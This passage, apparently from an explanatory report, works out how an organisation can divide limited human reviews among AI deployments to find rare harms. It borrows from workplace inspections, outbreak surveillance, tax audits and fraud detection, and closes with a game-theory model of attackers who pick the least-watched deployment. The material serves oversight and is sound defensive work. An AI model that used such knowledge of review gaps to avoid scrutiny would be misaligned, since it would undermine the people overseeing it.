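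They then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved under three other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the results. Inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and inspecting those where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries would have averted 2.2 times as many.

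Most of the improvement therefore came from using past incidents better. OSHA's list relied on a single year of data, and averaging over four years reduces the effect of chance. The alternative rules also appear to have ranked workplaces by the number of injuries, whereas OSHA used the rate per 100 workers. That probably moved inspections towards large workplaces, where one visit can protect more people.

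The step from 1.9 to 2.1 is harder to interpret because the model that predicted injuries used several years of past injuries as well as other features. These included each workplace's industry, size, age, location and earlier inspections, and a credit score that reflects how promptly the firm pays its bills. (A decade earlier, *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* had suggested financial turmoil as a warning sign.) The extra 10% or so is therefore the value of adding these features to a good incident record. Nobody tested the features without that record.

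AI monitors start with far fewer recorded harms. Workplaces in the study that OSHA had not selected for inspection averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, or about 18 in four years. Finding 18 harms would take about 9,000 random reviews in D and 360,000 in A. When incidents are this scarce, risk factors should be worth considerably more than an extra 10%, provided they predict harm about as well as the workplace features did, which is a big condition. Johnson and colleagues could train their model on thousands of workplaces, and its predictions explained about two thirds of the variation in injuries at workplaces left out of the training data. No AI monitor has published a risk score validated nearly as well.

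There is also some doubt about whether the inspections worked. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* used a randomised trial and a comparison of workplaces on either side of a cutoff, and found no statistically significant effects. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the foundation that supported the research, assessed an earlier version of the study by Johnson and colleagues. That version estimated that each inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries (p = 0.07), and the reviewers called the evidence highly suggestive but not yet strong. The later estimate of 9% is larger partly because it accounts for workplaces that were not selected in the lottery but were inspected in a later year. If the true effect is close to zero, the ratios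 of 1.9 and 2.2 matter little, because multiplying the effect by either would still give a very small number.

OSHA has since adopted a mix of criteria. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency can select a workplace if its injury rate is high, if the rate has been rising and is at least twice the private-sector average, if the rate is suspiciously far below the industry's average, or if the employer failed to submit its figures. A monitor could easily copy the last two criteria by giving extra reviews to a customer whose agents report far fewer incidents than similar agents elsewhere, and to any deployment whose alerts have stopped arriving.

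### Predicted harm and preventable harm

The best-performing rule in the study selected workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, which may not be the workplaces that will have the most injuries. For example, a foundry may have many injuries that an inspection would do little to prevent, while a warehouse has fewer but would fix its loading bay the week after a visit. Johnson and colleagues describe the best targets as workplaces that would do the work to reduce injuries after an inspection.

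The difference could be larger in AI deployments, where one repair can stop a fault everywhere it occurs. Suppose deployment C produces 100,000 transcripts a week, of which 50 are harmful, and a single faulty tool causes 20 of those. Deployment D produces 50,000 transcripts and 100 harms a week, each with a different cause. If all 1,000 reviews go to D, reviewers find two harms a week, but acting on each prevents little beyond that case. If all the reviews go to C, reviewers find one harm every two weeks and take about five weeks on average to find the faulty tool. Repairing it then prevents 20 harms a week for as long as the fault would have lasted. C is therefore the better place to look if the aim is prevention, even though its harm rate is a quarter of D's.

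Preventable harm is much harder to estimate than harm. Nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection, so Johnson and colleagues inferred the effect by comparing groups, using a lottery and more than 16,000 list entries. An organization monitoring four deployments, or even forty, has too few to do the same. It can at least record what happened after each harm it found, including whether the team responsible fixed anything and whether the harm came back. If harms found in one deployment have never led to a change, sending more reviewers there will not prevent much harm until someone fixes whatever is preventing changes.

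In the workplace study, the distinction made little difference (2.2 against 2.1), presumably because inspections tended to prevent the most injuries in workplaces that had many. Predicted harm may therefore be a good enough target when a monitor cannot estimate the effect of its reviews.

People may also behave differently because they expect scrutiny. Workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Johnson and colleagues compared the workplaces on either side that were not selected for inspection and found no difference in later injuries, so the threat of a visit alone seems to have had no effect. This simplified their comparison, since changing the rule would have affected only the workplaces that inspectors visited. People who deliberately misuse an AI system may respond to the threat alone, since they can move to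 another product when they notice that accounts like theirs are being closed.

### Following an outbreak across a map

Workplace inspectors choose from a list once a year, but disease surveillance is closer to weekly monitoring because each round of results affects where the next samples come from. Xiao, Presanis and colleagues at the University of Cambridge simulated this in *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026), using 169 sites on a square grid. Each of the 50 runs covered 60 weeks. Health workers could visit 35 sites a week and did 2,000 tests at each. An outbreak began at a site when more than 10% of its people were infected, and infection could spread to neighboring sites.

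After six weeks of random visits, a statistical model used recent results to estimate each site's chance of having an outbreak the following week. It could do this for unvisited sites too, because it assumed that neighbouring sites resemble each other. Xiao and colleagues compared five ways of using these estimates. Under the simplest, a site's chance of a visit was proportional to its estimated risk. The others set aside part of the choice for exploration:

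chance of a visit = (1 − ε) × share by risk + ε × share by exploration,

where ε was 0.1 in the main comparison. One version directed the exploration to sites that nobody had visited for a long time. The researchers call this recency, but it has nothing to do with recent incidents. Two other versions explored what they call the frontier, meaning sites with low estimated risk next to sites with high estimated risk. The frontier score is

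(neighbours' risk − own risk) × neighbours' risk,

or zero if the site's own risk is at least as high as its neighbours'. A site with a risk of 0.1 whose neighbours average 0.8 scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If its own risk were 0.7, it would score only 0.08. The neighbours' risk can be their average or the highest among them. The fifth method combined recency with a guaranteed minimum for sites on the frontier.

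| Rule | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | Detected by the second week | Mean delay if detected (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 79.1% | 35.8% | 53.7% | 1.20 |
| Risk and recency | 78.4% | 29.3% | 49.6% | 1.37 |
| Risk and frontier (average neighbour) | 81.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% | 1.04 |
| Risk and frontier (highest neighbour) | 81.3% | 39.9% | 59.2% | 1.04 |
| Risk, recency and frontier minimum | 78.0% | 30.0% | 50.1% | 1.34 |
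| Random sites | 64.9% | 19.1% | 35.1% | 1.78 |
| Same 35 sites every week | 20.5% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 0.08 |

Following estimated risk accounted for most of the gain over random visits, and exploring the frontier added two or three percentage points. With 25 visits a week, the risk-only rule detected 65.5% of outbreaks, about as many as 35 random visits a week detected. Exploring by recency gained nothing and made detection slower.

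The fixed sites have by far the shortest delay in the table, but only because the researchers averaged the delay over detected outbreaks alone. Health workers who are at a site every week notice an outbreak there almost at once, but they miss the four in five that begin elsewhere. A team that watches one AI deployment closely could likewise report an equally short detection time while knowing nothing about what was happening in the others.

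Visiting high-risk sites more often can also bias the estimated infection rate. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues weighted each result by 1 divided by its site's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the site would be visited that week. The correction made little difference in this simulation. Weighting raised detection from 81.3% to 82.4% with the highest-neighbour rule and lowered it from 79.1% to 78.5% with the risk-only rule. There was little to correct, because the unweighted estimates under all five adaptive rules were already within 0.4 percentage points of the true infection rate on average. Weighting also makes the estimates unstable, because results from sites with a tiny chance of a visit get enormous weights, which the researchers had to cap.

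None of this tests fixed risk factors, because the model learned from recent test results and from the map. The risk-only rule is therefore a sophisticated way of following recent activity. The simulated disease also persisted and spread to neighbours, which favours rules built on that assumption. And visits were far more informative than reviews of AI systems are. At a site with an outbreak, 2,000 tests find at least 200 infections on average, while 2,000 reviews in D find four harms. An AI monitor can therefore choose the right deployment and still find nothing, which was unlikely for health workers who chose the right site.

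### What a neighbour could be

AI deployments can be close to each other in ways other than physical distance. Two deployments may run the same model, so a prompt that defeats its safeguards in B may also work in A. They may use the same tool, so a flaw in the browser that D relies on could affect every other agent with that browser. They may share users, as when one person has accounts with a chat product and a coding agent. They may also belong to the same customer, whose engineers have copied one set of instructions into six products. Workplace researchers have also had to decide what counts as close. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, looked for effects of an inspection on other workplaces that had the same owner or were nearby.

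The frontier score needs only an estimate of risk for each deployment and a list of which ones are neighbours. Suppose the monitor estimates the chance that the harm rate is now above 1 in 1,000 as 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.6 for D. A and B are neighbours because they run the same model, and C and D are neighbours because they share a tool. A's frontier score is (0.8 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.56, and C's is (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.18. B and D score zero because each is riskier than its neighbour. If the monitor allocates 900 reviews in proportion to risk and 100 in proportion to frontier score, A gets 126 reviews, B 400, C 174 and D 300. Allocating all 1,000 in proportion to risk would have given A 56.

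Whether this would catch more harm depends on how failures spread between deployments, and almost nothing has been published about that. On the grid, infection took time to reach the next site, and a health worker could get there first. A faulty model update reaches every deployment of that model on the same day, so harm in B is a reason to check A immediately, and there is no gradual spread to track. A jailbreak that users share on a forum would behave more like an infection. A monitor can check its incident history for these patterns. If an incident in one deployment tended to precede incidents in others with the same tool, but not in others with the same customer, the monitor should treat deployments that share a tool as close to each other.

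### When a low-risk deployment is worth sampling

Some reviews are worth making because of what they reveal about other deployments. The same is true when regulators check medicines for poor quality or fakery. They buy samples from shops and clinics, but the fault may lie with a distributor or manufacturer further up the supply chain. They usually take most of their samples from places with high assessed risk. Wickett, Plumlee and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring sampling plan utility in post-marketing surveillance of medical products*, argue that risk alone is not enough to decide where to sample. A province where few medicines fail may still be worth sampling if its shops buy from an important distributor that the regulator knows little about.

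The number of earlier samples is not enough either, because five tests in one place may be worth as much as twenty in another, depending on what the regulator already knows and which suppliers the products came from. Wickett and colleagues also do not judge a plan by its chance of finding a bad product, because the regulator samples to decide where to act.

They therefore value a plan by how it is likely to affect the regulator's errors. Each possible error has a score and a weight. The score measures how far the estimated rate of bad products is from the true one, and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The weight measures how much accuracy matters at that true rate. It can be low where the rate is far above the threshold for action, since the regulator will act whatever the exact figure is. Multiplying the two gives the loss, and a good plan is likely to keep the total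 loss across all locations small.

In AI, a deployment corresponds to a shop, and the model or tool it shares with others corresponds to a distributor. Suppose a company adds an approval step to any agent with a harm rate above 1 in 1,000. After 20 finds in 10,000 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for D's rate runs from about 1 in 820 to 1 in 320. That whole interval is above the threshold, so the company will add the step to D, and further reviews of D would not affect that decision. Reviews of C might affect the decision about C, because nobody yet knows whether its rate is above the threshold. If C also uses a tool that the company plans to put into ten more products, a review of C informs the decisions about those products as well.

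This applies when the monitor's reviews are meant to support decisions. If the aim is to find as many harms as possible, D remains the best place to look, however precise the estimate of D's harm rate. The calculation also depends on correct links between locations. Wickett and colleagues assume that each sample's label identifies one supplier, and that every product passes through one supplier and one shop. But an agent that combines a model from one company, a browser from another and instructions from a third has several possible sources of harm in every transcript.

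### Risk factors as the starting estimate

A monitor can combine the two rules by using the risk score as its estimate for a deployment that nobody has reviewed, then gradually replacing that score with the deployment's own record. Greece's border testing did something like this with travellers, and the workplace model that predicted injuries also combined both kinds of evidence.

The formula is nearly the one that earlier pulled small samples towards an average. There, every deployment started from the same prior of one harm in 2,000 reviews. Now each starts from its own prediction. If the score predicts a harm rate of s, the prior is one harm in 1/s reviews. After x harms in n reviews, the estimated rate is

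(1 + x)/(1/s + n).

This is a weighted average of the prediction and the observed rate, in which the observed rate has weight n/(1/s + n). The two have equal weight when the monitor has made n = 1/s reviews, enough for the score to predict one find. That takes 667 reviews in D and 20,000 in A.

D's 250 clean reviews lower its estimate from the predicted 1 in 667 to 1/(667 + 250), or 1 in 917. With the common prior, the same reviews gave 1 in 2,250. The table applies the formula to all four deployments, using the record from the start of this section.

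| Deployment | Rate predicted by score | Record | Weight of record | Combined estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 20,000 | 0 in 1,250 | 6% | 1 in 21,250 | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 1 in 6,667 | 3 in 9,000 | 57% | 1 in 3,917 | 1 in 5,000 |
| C | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 27% | 1 in 2,750 | 1 in 2,000 |
| D | 1 in 667 | 0 in 250 | 27% | 1 in 917 | 1 in 500 |

Dividing 1,000 reviews in proportion to the combined estimates gives A 27, B 145, C 207 and D 621. That allocation finds 1.4 harms a week on average, five times as many as the incident rule. Allocating in proportion to the score alone would find slightly more, 1.6, because the score happened to be right about D and D's clean reviews moved the combined estimate in the wrong direction.

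The record is useful when the score is wrong. If D were really as safe as A, almost all its reviews would come back clean, and its estimate would fall below C's after about four weeks. With the score alone, D would keep getting 769 reviews a week until someone noticed the mistake. Features still matter after a deployment has built up a record, because they can change suddenly. When C gains web access, its predicted rate triples, and its estimate rises before anyone has reported a harm. If the monitor gives older results less weight, a neglected deployment's estimate now drifts back to what its features predict.

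How strong the prior should be depends on how good the score is. The version above suits a rather poor one, whose predictions are within a factor of two of the true rate about half the time. In general, the estimate is

(a + x)/(a/s + n),

and a larger a means more trust in the score. With a = 4, about four in five true rates should be within a factor of two of the prediction, and the record needs four times as many reviews to get the same weight. A monitor can choose a by comparing predictions with results across all its deployments. Until it has enough results, a = 1 is a cautious choice, since it lets a bad score lose its influence fairly quickly.

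The combination reacts slowly to sudden change, which is its one serious weakness. Suppose B's rate jumps to 1 in 100 and its 145 reviews that week find two harms. The formula raises B's estimated rate only from 1 in 3,917 to about 1 in 2,600, because 9,000 old reviews and a reassuring score outweigh the new evidence. The monitor would stay mostly on D, although B would now be five times as dangerous.

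One remedy is to allow for sudden jumps in harm rates. Suppose the monitor assigns a 1% chance in any week that a deployment's rate has jumped to 1 in 100. The probability of exactly two finds in 145 reviews is about 25% if B has jumped and less than 0.1% if it has not. Bayes' rule then raises the chance of a jump from 1% to about 76%. B's estimated rate becomes roughly 1 in 130, and it gets more than 800 of the next week's reviews. A single find would raise the chance of a jump only to about 9%, so one unlucky week would not move the whole team to B. The 1% is a guess that the monitor should revise as data accumulate on how often its deployments change. At B's new harm rate, 145 reviews find two or more harms in about 43% of weeks, so the monitor would probably detect the jump within two weeks. If B had been getting 20 reviews a week, detection would have taken much longer.

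## Keeping part of the capacity random

A combined estimate can correct a wrong risk score only if the deployment keeps getting reviews. A rule that closely follows the estimates assigns almost no reviews to deployments that look safe, so a mistake about one of them can last for years. To guard against this, a monitor can set aside an *exploration share*, the part of its capacity used to learn about deployments that current estimates would not prioritize.

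The simplest way to use that share is to choose what to review at random. Random reviews can find harms that no rule predicts, and they allow unbiased estimates of harm rates. They also make it harder for people who want to misuse a deployment to work out what won't be reviewed.

### Harms that no rule predicts

Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this can mislead them about what fraud looks like. If a model wrongly rates one type of claim as safe, nobody investigates those claims, so no investigation reveals the error.

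The paper recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, each with a chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one claim out of ten, and the model gives one a 30% probability of fraud and the other nine 10% each. The usual rule always picks the claim at 30%. The random rule picks it a quarter of the time and each of the others about 8% of the time. In simulations, the model learned the true pattern over time under this rule, though the paper does not prove that it always will.

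Customs offices have a similar problem. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) report in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* that most inspect only around 1–5% of imported goods, and that many reserve a small random sample to learn about new kinds of fraud. They simulated inspections using several years of trade records from three African countries. Inspecting a mixture of goods a model rated suspicious and goods it was unsure about eventually did better than inspecting only the suspicious ones.

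Random reviews find far fewer harms when harms are rare. A monitor that spreads 100 random reviews a week equally over the four deployments in the running example finds one harm every 15 weeks on average. Most of those harms are in the new web agent (D), which already gets priority under the risk score. In customer service (A), the monitor finds one harm about every 15 years on average.

But the monitor doesn't have to give every transcript the same chance of review. It can divide transcripts into *strata*, groups that share a feature such as language, tool use or screening score, and choose at random within each. In general chat (B), the screen described earlier missed 40 harmful transcripts a week among the about 990,000 it did not flag. Suppose half of the 40 are among the 20,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Reviewing a random transcript from that stratum is then about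 25 times as likely to find a missed harm as reviewing one from all the unflagged traffic.

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a version of this for card payments. Purely random checks often fall on payments the model has already classified with confidence, so investigators can check payments with middling scores instead. Because that would still miss fraud the model confidently passes, the paper also describes a mixture in which most exploratory checks go to uncertain cases and an occasional one goes to a payment chosen at random. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged traffic similarly guards against harms that monitoring fails to flag.

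### Weighting the reviews

When a monitor favours some transcripts, the share of harmful ones among its reviews no longer matches the share in the traffic. *Inverse-probability weighting*, which the Cambridge researchers applied to their simulated outbreaks, corrects for this. Let πᵢ be transcript i's inclusion probability, and let yᵢ be 1 if the transcript is harmful and 0 if it is not. The estimated number of harmful transcripts is

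Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum covers only the reviewed transcripts. Transcript i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds yᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The average of the whole sum is therefore the true number of harmful transcripts, provided that every transcript has some chance of selection.

Suppose a deployment produces 21,000 transcripts in a week, and its rather poor screen flags 1,000 of them. The monitor selects each flagged transcript with probability 0.8 and each unflagged one with probability 0.01.

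| Group | Transcripts | Harmful | Average reviews | Average finds | Weight of each find | Weighted finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 40 | 800 | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 21,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 33 | | 140 |

The true harm rate is 140 in 21,000, or 0.67%. Dividing the number of harms found by the number of reviews gives 3.3%, five times the true rate. The weighted estimate matches the true rate on average.

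In any one week, it may be far off. Reviewers find no harm in the unflagged group in about 37% of weeks, and the estimate is then around 40. When they find two there, it is around 240. If the monitor selects each transcript independently, the variance of the estimate is

Σ yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ,

this time summed over all transcripts. A harmful transcript with an inclusion probability of 0.8 adds 0.25 to the variance, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 99. The standard error in the example is about 100 harms, on a true total of 140. If the monitor cut the inclusion probability of unflagged transcripts to 0.001, the standard error would rise to more than 300.

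Capping the weights reduces this noise but introduces bias. With a cap of 20, the standard error falls to about 20, but the average estimate falls to 60, less than half the true number. For a single week, the typical error is slightly smaller with the cap (about 82 harms instead of 100). Averaging over 25 weeks cuts the uncapped estimate's error to about 20, but the capped estimate remains about 80 too low. A cap may be acceptable on a weekly chart, but it is a bad idea for an annual figure. Weighting made little difference in the Cambridge simulation, but it matters a great deal when reviewers read mostly flagged transcripts.

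A better way to reduce the variance is to raise the smallest inclusion probabilities. If reviewers read about 120 flagged and 880 unflagged transcripts, the standard error would halve to about 50, but they would find only 9 harms a week instead of 33.

### Daily estimates at Pinterest

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work there, describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It estimates *prevalence*, which they define as the share of all views that went to content that breaks a given policy. In its main form, the system gives item j a sampling weight of

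wⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε),

where Cⱼ is the number of views, sⱼ is a risk score from a safety model and ε is a small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The chance of drawing an item, pⱼ, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content has a chance of selection too. With Yⱼ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

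Σ (CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ (Cⱼ/pⱼ),

summed over the sampled items.

A language model labels the sample, and people check a random part of its work. On test items labelled by policy specialists, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%. Across three policy areas, the share of violating items was 6.0 to 11.4 times higher in samples drawn using the risk scores than in samples drawn by views alone. That is strong evidence that random sampling for rare harms need not be wasteful, at least where a risk score already works reasonably well.

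Pinterest's system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy and has an 80% chance of detecting a week-to-week change of 5.0–6.5% in prevalence. A monitor with 1,000 reviews a week could not detect changes nearly that small. By a similar calculation, detecting a 50% rise in D's harm rate would take about 31,000 reviews before the rise and as many after it. Tracking trends in rare harms will therefore require automated labels, with people checking a sample of them. Judging an agent's long run is also harder than judging an image. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare its harms are.

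Even a small rate of labelling errors can swamp a rare harm. Suppose a model labels transcripts from D, where 0.2% are harmful, and it recognises 90% of harmful transcripts but also labels 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. It will report a harm rate of 0.68%, more than three times the true one. If r is the share of harmful transcripts that the model recognises and f its false-positive rate, the corrected rate is

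(reported rate − f)/(r − f).

This recovers 0.2% when f is exactly right. If a validation test puts f at 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate is below 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues prefer to track the two error rates over time rather than build the correction into their main figure. They also found that day-to-day movements often came more from labelling decisions and changes in topic than from sampling error, so a larger sample would not have removed them.

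Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason for a monitor not to treat reports as a measure of where harm occurs.

### Finding tax and measuring it

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run two separate sets of audits. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to declare, and it chooses other returns by risk to recover money. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they could see what auditing any of those returns would have found. Each selection method they tested chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

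The paper's method, adaptive bin sampling, groups tax returns with similar predicted risk. It picks a group at random, favouring those with higher risk, and then a return at random within that group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the method can use inverse-probability weights. It can also guarantee each group a minimum chance of selection, which limits the variance of the weighted estimates.

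| How the audits were chosen | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some random; model estimates the rest | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random; estimate from random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, tuned for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
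| Adaptive bin sampling, tuned for less variance | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random audits. The differences among them were within the margin of error, but their estimates differed much more. Auditing only the returns with the highest predicted amounts gave a stable estimate that was 16.4% off on average. Adaptive bin sampling was almost exactly right on average, but a single estimate could easily be off by a quarter or more.

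The second method in the table used a model to fill in results for the returns nobody had audited. It seems to have come closest in a typical run, with an error of about 10% when the two kinds of error are combined. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. A company could reasonably accept that risk if it wants a rough guide for next month's reviews, but a regulator should not accept it when publishing harm rates, especially rates that companies might dispute.

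Tax audits are also easier to learn from. Nearly half of the random audits led to an adjustment of at least $200, so the model learned a lot even from audits chosen purely for revenue. In D, only 1 random review in 500 finds a harm, so a monitor that stopped exploring would learn far less from its remaining reviews.

### Dividing human checks among tasks

When automated labels cover everything, the monitor has to decide where people should check them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study this for organisations that want accurate averages on many tasks. For task q, let A be the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions, w the task's importance and c the cost of one human label. The best number of labels is proportional to

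√(wA/c).

If two tasks are equally important and take equal effort to check, the one with four times the unexplained variance therefore gets twice as many labels. This extends the square-root rule given earlier for estimating the overall harm rate.

Because A isn't known in advance, the researchers' method collects a few labels for every task, then gives each further label to the task with the highest value of wA/(cn²), where n is the number of labels the task has so far. It uses a cautiously high estimate of A, which makes tasks with few labels more likely to get another.

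They tested it on 68 survey questions that more than 2,000 Americans had answered, using GPT-4o's predictions from a profile of each person. The predictions didn't help for 38% of the questions. The table gives the extra error compared with an allocation that used the true variances, and roughly how many extra labels would make up the difference.

| Method | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
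| Cautious estimates | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Equal numbers for every task | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| Random share that shrinks over time | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| Pilot on 30% of labels, then a fixed plan | 21.1% | 19.7% |

A method that always followed its current estimates, with no exploration after the first few labels, had 127.6% extra error because it never corrected early estimates that were wrong by chance. But exploration did not always help. In simulations where the tasks were nearly alike, giving each task the same number of labels led to 2.2% extra error, compared with 6.2% for the cautious method.

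The first few labels are enough to show variation in survey answers, but usually not in rare harms. With 1,000 labels, each of the 68 tasks gets about 15 on average. Fifteen reviews of D would all come back clean 97% of the time, making the variance appear to be zero. A monitor should therefore base its first allocation on risk scores and rely on measured variances only after it has found some harms. The pilots' failure is also a reason not to set a whole year's allocation from a short audit.

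### How large the random share should be

A fixed percentage is the easiest rule to explain. For prediction models that start to fail on part of their input, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends using about 20–50% of the labelling budget for exploration. It advises against shares as high as 80% because they spread the labels over so many areas that the monitor takes too long to return to a suspicious one.

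In the running example, the effect of random reviews on the number of harms found depends on where those reviews would otherwise go. If the monitor puts all 1,000 reviews on D, it finds 2 harms a week. Spreading 10% of them equally over the four deployments lowers that to 1.87, 20% lowers it to 1.74, and 50% lowers it to 1.34. If the monitor has mistaken C for the worst deployment, random reviews increase the number of harms found.

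No single percentage of random reviews suits everyone. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, found that the best amount of exploration differed for each of four African countries' customs data. A percentage also doesn't show how many reviews each deployment gets. Ten per cent of 1,000 reviews, split evenly, is 25 for each of four deployments but only two or three for each of forty.

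A minimum number of reviews per deployment avoids this, and the monitor can calculate it from the harm rate it aims to detect. By the rule of three, if the harm rate rises to r, a 95% chance of finding at least one case within T weeks takes about 3/(rT) reviews a week. Catching a rise to 1 in 100 within six weeks therefore takes 50 reviews a week for each deployment. With a capacity of 1,000 reviews a week, that uses 20% for four deployments and 60% for twelve, while forty would need twice the capacity. The monitor could then accept a longer delay, or pool deployments that share a model and set a minimum for each group. Groups that are too broad mix affected deployments with unaffected ones, while very narrow groups can be so numerous that their minimums again exceed capacity.

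The exploration share can also shrink as the monitor learns. In the survey experiment, all choices were random at first, and the random share was then set at five times the number of tasks, divided by the number of labels so far. For four deployments, that is 20/t after t reviews, so only 2% of reviews would be random by the end of the first week. A whole year of 52,000 reviews would contain fewer than 200 random ones, far too few to check A or B. For rare harms, the share should depend on how much the monitor has learned about each deployment rather than on the total number of reviews.

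Knowledge also goes out of date, so Mai and colleagues let the exploration share rise as well as fall. Their method compares incoming goods with those of the previous four weeks and scores the difference from 0 to 1. It considers exploration shares within 25 percentage points of that score, favouring those that have recently led to more accurate selections. An AI monitor could also compare new traffic with recent traffic, but it finds too few harms to show quickly which share works best. Comparing traffic will also miss a new model that behaves worse on the same requests.

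For most teams monitoring for rare harms, a minimum amount of random review for each deployment is probably the best starting point. They can raise the minimum for a few weeks after any change of model, tools or permissions, and lower it for a deployment with a long clean record.

### Checking that a low risk stays low

A deployment like A may need only enough reviews to show that its harm rate is still acceptable. Border inspectors who concentrate on high-risk cargo also need to check whether the rest has become dangerous. Some take a fixed sample of 600 items, which has a 95% chance of including a contaminated one if 0.5% of items are contaminated. *Adaptive sampling method to monitor low-risk pathways with limited surveillance resources* (Le, Waring and colleagues, 2023) proposes adjusting the sample size based on past results.

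Regulators first choose the highest contamination rate they can accept, for example 0.5%. The method then sets a lower warning level from past data, at the point that the true rate is 95% likely to be below. After each round of samples, the cargo gets one of three statuses:

- Green means that the rate is at least 95% likely to be below the warning level.
- Orange means that this is no longer so, but the rate is still at least 95% likely to be below the acceptable limit.
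- Red means that even the acceptable limit is in doubt.

The recommended sample size gives a 95% chance of losing green status if the true rate has risen above the acceptable limit. That 95% is an average over the rates that are plausible given past data. If contamination was found in 6 of 10,000 samples, the warning level is about 0.11% and the recommended size for the next period is 756 samples. When contamination was very rare, the recommended size was close to 600, about half as many as under an earlier method.

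Orange status is a reason to investigate further, and the method calls for more samples at that point. In simulations with a limit of 0.5%, red status became frequent only when the true rate was above 3%, because the 10,000 old samples outweighed the 756 new ones. A monitor that waited for red would usually miss even a fivefold breach of the limit. The method also assumes that inspectors never overlook contamination and that it is spread randomly through the cargo, and neither assumption is safe for AI transcripts.

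Testing only whether a rate is below a limit saves the most reviews when the limit is far above the true rate. Showing that A's rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews that find no harm, a tiny fraction of the number needed to estimate the rate. At the minimum of 50 reviews a week, that takes 60 weeks. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would take more than 11 years.

### Staying unpredictable

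The analysis so far assumes that the rate of harm does not depend on which deployments are monitored. But people who intend misuse may choose the deployment with the least scrutiny. Game theory offers a simple model of this choice.

Suppose a company runs a payments agent and a chat product. Each day, an attacker targets one of them. A successful attack does 3 units of harm on the payments agent and 1 on the chat product. The monitor can inspect one deployment a day and always stops an attack there. The attacker knows how often the monitor inspects each deployment but not which one it will inspect that day, and loses nothing by getting caught.

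If the monitor always inspects the payments agent, the attacker always targets the chat product and the company loses 1 a day. If the monitor alternates on a schedule that the attacker knows, the company loses 3 one day and 1 the next, an average of 2. If the monitor instead inspects the payments agent with probability p and the chat product otherwise, the expected loss is 3(1 − p) when the attacker targets payments and p when the attacker targets chat. At p = 0.75, the expected loss is 0.75 for either target. At any other p, the attacker can cause a higher expected loss by choosing the less protected target.

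Assigning inspections based on recent finds would upset this balance. In equilibrium, the attacker targets the chat product three quarters of the time because the monitor inspects it less, so an inspection there stops an attack 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the payments agent. A monitor that moved all its inspections to the chat product because they found more there would leave the payments agent uninspected and lose 3 a day.

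The result depends on how reliably inspections stop attacks. If an inspection stops an attack with probability d, the best p is (2 + d)/(4d), which exceeds 1 when d is below two thirds. The monitor should then always inspect the payments agent, because it is the more tempting target even when inspected. The model is therefore a better fit for choices such as where to switch on the most thorough monitoring for a day than for random reviews. Reading a random 250 of a deployment's 100,000 weekly transcripts will almost never catch someone who makes only one attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of including at least one attempt by someone who needs 1,000 that week.

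## Deciding when to move the monitor

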